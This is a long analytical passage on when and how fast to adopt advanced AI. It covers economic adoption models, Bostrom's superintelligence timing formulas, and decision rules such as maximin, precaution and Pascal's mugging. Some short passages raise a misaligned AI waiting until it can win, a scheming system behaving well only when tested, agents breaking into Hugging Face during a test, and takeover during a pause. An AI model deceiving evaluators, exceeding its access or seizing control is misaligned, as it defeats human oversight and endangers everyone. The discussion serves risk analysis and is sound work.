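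Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a disaster that has an initial probability of 20 per cent and would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that had switched would be stuck, and the damage per sector would be between one and five times its output. A sector that switches at the start therefore has a yearly risk of getting stuck of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. Because being stuck is permanent, the losses add up over all future years. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6, getting stuck with damage three times its output would cost a sector about 193 times its initial yearly output in present value. Each year of early use thus has an expected cost of nearly a full year's output, while at the start the new technology is no better than the old.

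Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up later. In this example, it takes about 40 years to reach every sector. Under the formula, adoption reaches about 3 per cent of sectors after 20 years and 29 per cent after 30. By year 30, the probability of a disaster has fallen to about 5 per cent.

A technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. With growth of 3.8 per cent instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the disaster worse, because the damage grows with the technology's ability. It also moves more of the benefits into the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should instead adopt a faster-improving technology sooner, though still gradually.

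Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too fast, because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by supposing that a company bears only the square root of the social damage, so that it counts a harm of 4 as 2. On the slower growth path, companies would have adopted the technology in about 92 per cent of sectors after 30 years, when 29 per cent would be best. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its companies ignore would correct this. If regulators can't set separate taxes, they could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

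The result depends heavily on how people learn. In the model, they become more confident as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can often recognise possible misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early use might increase learning or risk, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. If most of the learning came from use, society would learn much less from 20 years of almost no adoption than the model implies.

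Quiet years are also reassuring only if the disaster could have happened during them. If it took an average of 100 years to arrive instead of 20, its probability after 40 quiet years would still be about 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the original example. If a misaligned AI would wait until it was strong enough to win, quiet years before that point would hardly lower the probability.

In the model, the new technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anybody adopts it. In reality, sales pay for much of the research on AI, so slow adoption would probably slow its progress. People who want the benefits would then lose more by waiting, but safety researchers would have more time.

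For these reasons the 40- and 60-year figures are poor guides to policy, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves advise caution about their conclusions. Their mechanism is more convincing for ordinary uses of AI, which a hospital can adopt while a power station waits. A superintelligence that could take over would endanger every sector as soon as one company launched it, so keeping it out of the power station would not keep any options open.

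### Keeping the ability to act later

The economist Joshua Gans finds that rules applied after harm has occurred, particularly liability, do better than prior restrictions in many scenarios. Liability lets people use a technology and learn from it, and regulators needn't guess in advance which uses will be harmful. It works well where victims can sue and the company can pay. It gives much less protection against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company, and none against one that destroys the courts.

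In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock emphasise another problem with waiting for the harm to become clear. Governments that act too late on AI may no longer be able to do anything useful, although acting too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules. Winter and Bullock want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open, and to start building the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. This is close to Sunstein's advice to buy an option. A government might, for example, pay for inspectors before it knew whether it would ever need to stop a launch.

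In the worked example, waiting is worth 72 only if people learn the truth and can then prevent the act in the bad case. If they learn the truth but prevent the act in only half of the bad cases, waiting is worth 45, the same as if they had failed to recognise half of those cases.

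## When to build superintelligence: models that weigh risk against delay

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, people die every year it is delayed whom it could have saved, but launching it too early could kill everybody. Several researchers have tried to calculate how long to wait. Their answers range from no time to millions of years, mostly because they differ on whose lives to count.

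### Counting everyone who could ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, more than 10^13 possible lives would be lost for every second of delay. If future people could live as minds running on computers, Bostrom estimates the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

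Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though any delay loses potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. He calculates that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of that time, which equals the average loss from a 1 per cent chance of extinction. On the same assumption, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion.

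The calculation assumes that a life counts just as much if it is one of trillions or begins in the distant future. Bostrom thinks his conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but discounting by a steady 1 per cent a year would invalidate the figure of 10 million years, because a life 1,000 years from now would count for only about 1/23,000 of a life today. Philosophers also disagree about whether vast stakes should decide the matter when their probability is tiny, a problem they call fanaticism.

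Bostrom noted in 2003 that the answer changes for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Such a person has to weigh the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives against the risk that the technology kills everyone. He left that calculation for later.

### Counting only people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates when to build superintelligence by weighing the risk against the harm of delay. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously.

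In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, L1 the number they would have if it went well, and x the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching gives an average of (1 − x) × L1 years, so it raises life expectancy if

x < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the age of a typical person. For L1, he supposes new medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

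The limit depends heavily on L1. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. The model assumes that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, L1 would average 176 years and the limit would be 77 per cent. Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* say that a failed launch might be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to enslave everyone else for ever. If failure were as bad as 1,400 healthy years are good, the limit would fall to about 49 per cent.

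Bostrom warned in the same discussion that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy under its assumptions. A gamble can raise average life expectancy and still be a terrible idea. Most people, for example, would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and instant death, even with a small bonus for winning.

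### What a year of delay has to achieve

People can also launch later, when the system may be safer. Let p be the risk if they launch now, p′ the risk if they launch in a year, and m the share of people who die of other causes in the meantime. Launching now leaves a share 1 − p of today's population alive, and waiting leaves (1 − m)(1 − p′). Waiting therefore saves lives on balance if

p − p′ > (1 − p) × m/(1 − m)

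The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. If the risk is 20 per cent, a year's delay has to cut it by more than about 0.65 percentage points to save lives overall. The figure is below 0.8 because a fifth of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

Under this condition, the cut in risk needed to justify the delay varies widely between people. It is about 0.06 percentage points for a healthy 20-year-old and almost nine points for an 85-year-old with a one in ten chance of dying within the year. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, and that those who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, would make the best launch date earlier still.

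Somebody who cares mainly about humanity's survival would replace m with the annual chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. In Damon Binder's 2021 model of this kind, people wait as long as safety improves faster than these other dangers accumulate. If the other dangers came to 0.1 per cent a year, a one-year delay would be justified if it cut a 20 per cent risk from AI by at least 0.08 percentage points.

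### How long the wait should be

To find the best launch date, Bostrom supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Let r be the rate at which the risk falls, m0 the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. Average life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

His values for m0 and m1 are 1/40 and 1/1,400. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, people should launch once the remaining risk is below about 19 per cent. If research removes half the risk each year, they should wait until it is about 3 per cent, which doesn't take long. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at any risk below 69 per cent, because waiting achieves little. The wait is therefore short when progress is very fast or very slow, and longest when progress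 is at a rate between the two.

Bostrom then adds three complications. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries much more than the value of the next few decades. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the limit in the simplest model falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after superintelligence is also better, people lose more by postponing it. People may also value their next ten years more than ten years added at the age of 1,000, which makes them more cautious. Each row in the table keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one.

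| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Later life is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait |
| Extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

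Bostrom emphasises that most of the waits are short, but the differences within each column are at least as important. In the last column, a 3 per cent discount rate changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and there is no established correct rate.

The death rate of 2.5 per cent a year also overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom chose it because it gives people 40 more years on average, but it is about three times the real rate. Most people alive today are far from old age, so most of the deaths will come later than his formula implies. The real rate would rise as the present population aged during a wait, so 1 per cent is a fairer figure for the next decade. With that figure, the top-left entry in the table rises from eight months to more than eight years.

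### Fast to the harbour, slow to dock

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system that could become superintelligent, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and finally a long slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

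If so, a year's delay just before full deployment is worth more than a year's delay now. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing before using it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some, people should even speed up the earlier work to reach the period of rapid safety research sooner.

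He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Developers test it repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is better than choosing a date in advance because developers can act on what they learn from the tests. But the tests are weak, since a system with a constant 20 per cent risk would pass three in a row about half the time. They would be much weaker if a scheming system recognised them and behaved well, a possibility the model leaves out.

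The plan also depends on keeping the system safely contained during the pause before full deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so an AI can do harm before it is fully deployed. A system capable of taking over might do so during the pause, while researchers were making rapid progress. Moving quickly towards such a system also leaves less time to strengthen the sandboxes and monitors needed to contain it.

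Somebody must also be able to stop development at the right moment. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to pause while it is ahead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, which may be too short for the pause he recommends. A government ban or an international treaty could last longer, but he worries that it might become permanent, push the work into military or secret programmes, or require a dangerously powerful body to enforce it. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI could also advance explosively once the ban ended.

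A commenter objects that most of these are dangers of a failed pause, and that a well-designed pause would cover chips and algorithms too. This is a fair reply to anyone who opposes pauses in principle. But governments can only choose to attempt a pause, so they still have to consider how it might fail.

### Riches or longer life

The economist Charles Jones (2024) asks a similar question about economic growth in *The AI Dilemma*, which considers when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. According to a summary of his talk for Markus Academy (2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year makes people richer but also adds to the chance of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

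Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. A planner should stop using it when another year's growth would add less to people's well-being than 1 per cent of the well-being they would lose through extinction.

- **Slow decline.** Suppose that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. On a scale where life is worth 6 units at the start, a year's growth adds 0.1. The planner stops when life is worth 10 units, since 1 per cent of 10 is 0.1. That takes 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction.
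- **Fast decline.** Suppose instead that each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. With the same starting value, the planner stops after about four and a half years. People are then 57 per cent richer, and the total risk is about 4 per cent.

The growth and the danger are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much people value additional wealth. Someone who already has a warm house and enough food gains little from a second house but could lose everything.

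Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. This brings the two models' conclusions closer together and suggests that the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on AI's medical benefits. If superintelligence made people rich but didn't help them live longer, Jones's reasoning would often favour stopping early.

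His planner can end the danger by stopping the use of AI, which would not be possible after a takeover. The simple model also doesn't let people use a pause to make AI safer. Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), adds this possibility. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code behind his results on pauses had contained an error, and that the corrected code favoured a pause for some parameter values. Such models help show which assumptions matter, but their results are too sensitive to those assumptions to set a date for building superintelligence.

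### Future people and consent

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised many readers because he had done so much to persuade people that future generations matter. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the paper's restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can say he is only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers remember the surgery analogy and the case for speed. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which question they publish on first, especially if a disaster might prevent them from getting to the other.

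Replying to similar criticism under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he doesn't think this moral view is correct all things considered, but that it is worth studying by itself because it may be part of a more plausible view. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and his title and introduction both state the restriction. But some sentences in the paper omit it, such as the claim that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

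Even a little concern for future people makes the best wait before launch much longer. One commenter recalculated it for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch falls from about 19 to about 6 per cent.

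The same commenter points out that the simplest model assigns the same value to a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live longer. Most people would find the second option monstrous, though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and that the second option treats people very unequally. These are good reasons to reject the second option, but they don't justify accepting the first, and his model doesn't include the end of humanity as a loss beyond the individual deaths.

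Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, and only he dies if it fails, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking a step this large, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

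In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it helps to know which way to nudge them. He is right that the two questions are separate, but if he is also right about how the decision will be made, people with no authority to take the risk could use calculations like his as an excuse. A majority vote wouldn't solve everything either, since healthy people could outvote those who are dying, or the majority could impose the risk on a minority that had refused it.

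### Other ways to live longer

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from medicine, and he accepts that his conclusion could change considerably if people could get that medicine without superintelligence. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because they would be less likely to die in those 50 years than they now are in ten.

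But he treats such a breakthrough as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate how likely it is. A forum critic finds this odd in a paper that models the pace of safety research in so much detail. The objection is strong, because weaker AI systems that design drugs or analyse cells might supply part of the benefit at much lower risk. If they halved the death rate, a 20 per cent risk would have to fall by only about 0.3 percentage points to justify a year's delay, half as much as before.

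Bostrom replies that longevity research has been slow, and that new treatments might be too expensive to reach most of the world quickly. Another possibility is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anybody signs up. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence will speed up longevity research, and takes this as another reason to pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to use more of today's AI for medicine, which would make a later pause less harmful.

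### A slowdown of a year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down by a year or two. Häggström had criticised one of Amodei's earlier essays for insisting that pushing forward was the only option. A slowdown now would come before anyone has a system ready to become superintelligent, which is earlier than Bostrom recommends. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, companies may not notice when a system reaches that point, and could easily miss the chance to pause then.

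Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, the lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate. Counting only people now alive, a one-year delay saves lives if it cuts the risk below about 9.3 per cent, and a two-year delay does so if it cuts the risk below about 8.5 per cent. That seems a modest target for two years of serious work on alignment and security, though nobody can measure the risk accurately enough to confirm that developers have reached it.

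So far companies have reported much smaller steps, such as Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks and OpenAI's slower releases. If the whole industry had stopped for six weeks, cutting a 10 per cent risk by about 0.08 percentage points would have justified the lost time. But when one company waits while its rivals continue, superintelligence may arrive at almost the same date. The delay would then do the sick little harm, but it would also give the world little extra time to prepare.

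## Decision rules for very large stakes and uncertain probabilities

The timing models compare average outcomes, so using them requires a probability of failure, which nobody can measure for superintelligence. Some decision rules work without probabilities, while others use them but treat a catastrophe differently from ordinary losses. People who agree about all the facts can therefore still disagree about what to do if they use different rules.

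### Three rules and one table

Suppose people can build superintelligence now, later or never, and don't know whether today's safety methods work. If the methods work, building now is worth +100 and building later is worth +80, because the benefits arrive late. If the methods fail, building now is worth −1,000 and building later is worth −50, because people who wait discover the problem in time. Never building is worth 0 either way.

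| Choice | Methods work | Methods fail | Average at 1% risk of failure | Average at 10% risk of failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −1,000 | 89 | −10 | 1,000 |
| Build later | +80 | −50 | 78.7 | 67 | 50 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

**Expected value.** If the methods fail with probability p, building now is worth 100 − 1,100p on average and building later is worth 80 − 130p. Building now has the highest average when p is below about 2.1 per cent, building later when p is between that and about 62 per cent, and never building when p is higher still. The first threshold depends on how bad people think the disaster would be, and falls to about 0.2 per cent if they value it at −10,000 instead of −1,000.

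**Maximin** selects the option with the best worst case. The worst cases are −1,000, −50 and 0, so it favours never building. It needs no probabilities, but it ignores them even when people have them. It would still favour never building if building later were worth a million in the good case and lost only 1 in the bad case.

The **minimax regret** rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between what people get and the most they could have got in the same circumstances. If the methods work, building now is best, so never building has a regret of 100 and building later has a regret of 20. If the methods fail, never building is best, so building later has a regret of 50 and building now has a regret of 1,000. The rule therefore favors building later, which has a maximum regret of 50.

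Minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as losses, which makes it less one-sided than maximin. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option it favours. Suppose people could also spend heavily on defences that would be worth +60 if the methods fail and −200 if they work. The largest regret from building later rises to 110, while the largest regret from never building stays at 100. The rule now favours never building, even though it rejects the defences, whose largest regret is 300.

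Building later does well in the table because of its option value. If people learned nothing while they waited, building later would also risk −1,000. It would then be worse on average than building now, and worse than never building under minimax regret.

### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties often deal with uncertain harms through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form, which says that governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For example, a government with good evidence that a chemical causes cancer can't wait for certainty before regulating it. This form is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't specify how strict a government should be. Supporters of light testing for AI and supporters of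 a worldwide ban could both accept it.

The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 states a strong form of the precautionary principle, under which activities should not go ahead when people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. This form is clearer, but it may be impossible to follow. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market because of unknown side effects leaves patients with the disease. A ban on superintelligence might deprive people of a cure or give a careless rival time to build it first. If every option has effects that nobody fully understands, the strong form forbids them all. Sunstein is the best-known critic to make this objection.

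Precaution can also be self-defeating when people apply it to one decision at a time. A country that rejects each new vaccine because of rare side effects may have no protection when an epidemic arrives.

Supporters answer that the precautionary principle applies only to realistic threats, and the philosopher Hopster notes that scholars who work on the principle all seem to agree on this. The restriction rules out far-fetched objections, such as the philosopher Neil Manson's point that any precaution might conceivably cause a catastrophe of its own. But people still need rough probabilities to decide which threats are realistic.

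### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends a narrower version. He treats precaution as maximin and adapts the conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
- They care little about gaining more than maximin guarantees them.
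- The options they reject have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

A well-fed hiker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom meets all four conditions. She doesn't know the odds that it is poisonous, she would gain only a snack, and she could die, which is a realistic danger with wild mushrooms. A starving hiker may reasonably eat it, because she cares a great deal about what she could gain.

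AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since extinction is one possible outcome. It probably meets the condition about realism too, given estimates as high as Evan Hubinger's. It only partly meets the condition about probabilities, because nobody has reliable figures but people do have some knowledge of the risks. Most would agree, for example, that a superintelligence is more dangerous than a chess program.

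How much people care about the gains depends on their age and health, as in Bostrom's timing model, and on what they would give up. A healthy person loses little if superintelligence arrives two years later, but might lose centuries of life if it never arrives. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a delay much better than a permanent ban, even though maximin, as applied in the table, favours never building superintelligence.

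Maximin is also useful only if some option has a tolerable worst case. In the table, never building superintelligence is worth exactly 0, but a real world without it could still suffer an engineered pandemic that AI might have stopped. If every option could end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution, and that a set of practices from navigation does so better than Gardiner's principle. Without deciding how to rank worst cases, a careful captain can keep well clear of a reef, check the ship's position by a second method and slow down in fog. AI developers can likewise add monitors and release systems in stages whether they prefer maximin or expected value. These practices are little help, though, when developers have to decide whether to launch at all.

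### When a loss ends the game

Averages are especially misleading when people take the same risk repeatedly and one loss ends the game. Suppose a gambler stakes all her money on each toss of a coin, tripling it on heads and losing it on tails. Each toss raises her average wealth by half, so after ten tosses the average is about 58 times what she started with. But that average comes entirely from the 1 in 1,024 chance that she tosses ten heads and has 59,049 times her original stake, and in every other case she is broke.

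The same thing happens more slowly with small risks. If each new AI system has an independent 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. After 1,000 systems it is about 1 in 23,000. People who keep launching such systems will almost certainly cause a disaster, even though each launch might look worthwhile by itself because it offers a 99 per cent chance of great benefits.

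Part of the remedy is to judge the whole series of launches together. To keep the total risk from 100 launches below 10 per cent, the risk of each would have to stay below about 0.1 per cent. The risk per launch must also fall over time. If the first launch has a 1 per cent risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, humanity has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving them all, however many there are.

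A gambler who only wants the highest average wealth has no reason to stop, even when she considers the whole series of bets, because her average keeps rising as long as she plays. She has a reason to stop only if she cares more about losing everything than about gaining extra millions. Most people do, as Jones's model of economic growth assumes.

### The dismal theorem

The expected loss can also be infinite because of disasters too rare for anyone to have observed. Suppose a harm of 1 has a 1 in 10 chance, and every tenfold increase in the harm makes it five times less likely. A harm of 10 then has a 1 in 50 chance, and a harm of 100 has a 1 in 250 chance. These contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to the expected loss, and because each step adds twice as much as the last, the total grows without limit. If every tenfold increase instead made the harm twenty times less likely, the contributions would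 be 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and the total would be 0.2.

Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly. The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people should expect fat tails whenever they face a possible catastrophe they don't understand well. His "dismal theorem" works roughly as follows:

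1. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's. The poorer people are, the more they value an extra unit of consumption. Its value is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures how much they dislike risk. If η is 2 and people have a tenth of what they have today, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to them.
2. Leaving aside the discount for time, the amount people should give up today to secure one more unit in the future is the average of C^(−η).
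3. If the logarithm of C followed a bell curve and people knew how wide the curve was, this average would be finite.
4. They don't know the width, and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty gives the curve fatter tails.
5. Far out in the bad tail, the probability of a disaster now shrinks more slowly than the harm grows, so the average is infinite.

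More data improves probability estimates for ordinary outcomes but never fully fixes them for extreme disasters, because they are too rare to provide many observations.

Weitzman avoids an infinite price for protection by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor, which he derives from how much people would pay to avoid destruction. With η at 2, an ordinary estimate of the value of a human life puts the floor at about 1 per cent of today's consumption. If people value the survival of civilisation ten times as highly, the floor is about 0.1 per cent. The amount they should pay rises without limit as the floor falls, and nobody knows how to choose the floor.

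The climate economist Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but thought the theorem's conditions rarely hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) gave the example of a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions about how people value consumption near zero, they should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

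Nordhaus also notes that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they would give no reason to choose one policy over another. He checked the records of 188 countries since 1950 for tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. Falls in output of at least 15 per cent within a decade were common, but very deep falls were too rare, unless people dislike risk far more than they normally seem to. He still thinks rare disasters can matter a great deal, and lists "robotic enslavement" among those that deserve attention.

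Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that his basic ideas don't depend on the particular mathematics. He also noted that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same kind of formula for the value of consumption. If that formula gives absurd results in extreme cases, those models are unreliable there too. Both economists have a point. The infinity comes from assumptions that few people would accept, but removing it doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing an unprecedented catastrophe.

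The theorem matters less for AI than it first appears. If only people now alive count, extinction means about 8 billion deaths, so the expected loss is finite. Many people who worry about AI also don't think the disaster is very unlikely.

### Pascal's mugging

If a decision rule lets a large enough prize outweigh any improbability, anyone can exploit it by promising a larger prize. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this problem, which Yudkowsky named, with an unarmed mugger. He tells Pascal that he has magical powers and will reward him tomorrow if he hands over his wallet. Pascal values the money in it as much as one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

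Being more sceptical wouldn't have protected Pascal from the mugger, who could have promised him a larger reward. The historical Pascal, the French mathematician, argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God, but the mugger's argument requires only a large finite reward.

Some philosophers reply that Pascal should consider other unlikely possibilities. Perhaps another stranger with magical powers will reward him just as generously for *keeping* his wallet, in which case the two chances cancel out. This is a sensible answer to a mugger with no evidence for his story, but it doesn't help when the evidence slightly favours one side.

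Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson gives a more realistic case. A donor can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or on a project to simulate brains on computers. The project might let worthwhile lives continue almost for ever, but it is probably physically impossible. If the possible future is large enough, the simulation project has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast good is better than a certain modest good.

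### Why every way out has a cost

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), show that it is hard to avoid fanaticism. Suppose a charity is certain to save one life. Somebody offers it a 99 per cent chance of saving ten lives instead, which looks like a good trade. The next trade also cuts the chance by a hundredth and multiplies the lives by ten, and so does every trade after that. After 2,000 such trades, the charity has about a 1 in 540 million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and will almost certainly save nobody. It has three ways to respond:

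- It can take every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless, because it gives up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous.
- It can refuse at some point. They call this timid, because the charity then turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a small drop in its chance of success.
- It can accept that each trade is an improvement but deny that the last position is better than the first. Somebody could then charge it a small fee to go back to the start, and lead it through the same trades again.

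*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. A charity that ignores any chance below one in a million might spend everything on a project just above that line and nothing on a nearly identical one just below it. If the charity instead puts a ceiling on how much total value the world can contain, the value of saving a life today depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and so partly on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Someone who rejects fanaticism may also have to refuse a gamble that she already knows she would accept if she learned more.

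Compared with such results, Wilkinson finds fanaticism "highly plausible". The problems he identifies with rejecting it are real, but a consistent fanatic also has to give the mugger his wallet, and one can reasonably find that harder to believe than that a choice should depend, strangely, on facts about ancient Egypt. Nobody has found a decision rule that avoids all of these problems.

### Risks in whole percentage points

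Someone who worries about AI doesn't have to settle this dispute if the risk is as high as many estimates suggest. Even without counting future generations, a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, and a 1 per cent chance to about 80 million. If the chance were 1 in 10 quadrillion, like the mugger's, the expected number of deaths would be less than one in a million, and people could reasonably ignore it. Even the timid take precautions against a 10 per cent risk, and few people would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

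The dispute matters more to an individual, because one person may be able to do little about even a large risk. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing that even everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting humanity's future. Buying the pint would make almost no difference to the risk to humanity, even if that risk is substantial.

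Many worthwhile actions fall between buying the pint and governing a country. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working to reduce extinction risk to voting. One vote seldom decides an election, yet few people think voters are victims of Pascal's mugging. If 10,000 researchers together reduced the risk by one percentage point, each would reduce it by one in a million on average, saving about 8,000 expected lives among people now alive. A government or company deciding whether to launch a superintelligence may change the risk by several percentage points at once.

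Some arguments for caution rely on tiny probabilities and vast numbers. *Astronomical Waste*, for example, claims that cutting the risk by one in a billion can justify a year's delay. Someone who rejects fanaticism can reasonably reject this claim and still support a year's delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point.

### Maxipok and its critics

Bostrom proposed a simpler rule of thumb, called maxipok, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, maxipok depends on how likely a catastrophe is, not just on whether one is possible.

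In the table, building now is the only choice that risks −1,000, so maxipok rules it out if the other choices avoid existential catastrophe. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could have. If never building led to that, maxipok would favour building later. Otherwise, the two would tie.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Beyond Existential Risk* that maxipok ignores smaller improvements to the long-term future. In their example, terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But that government would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable.

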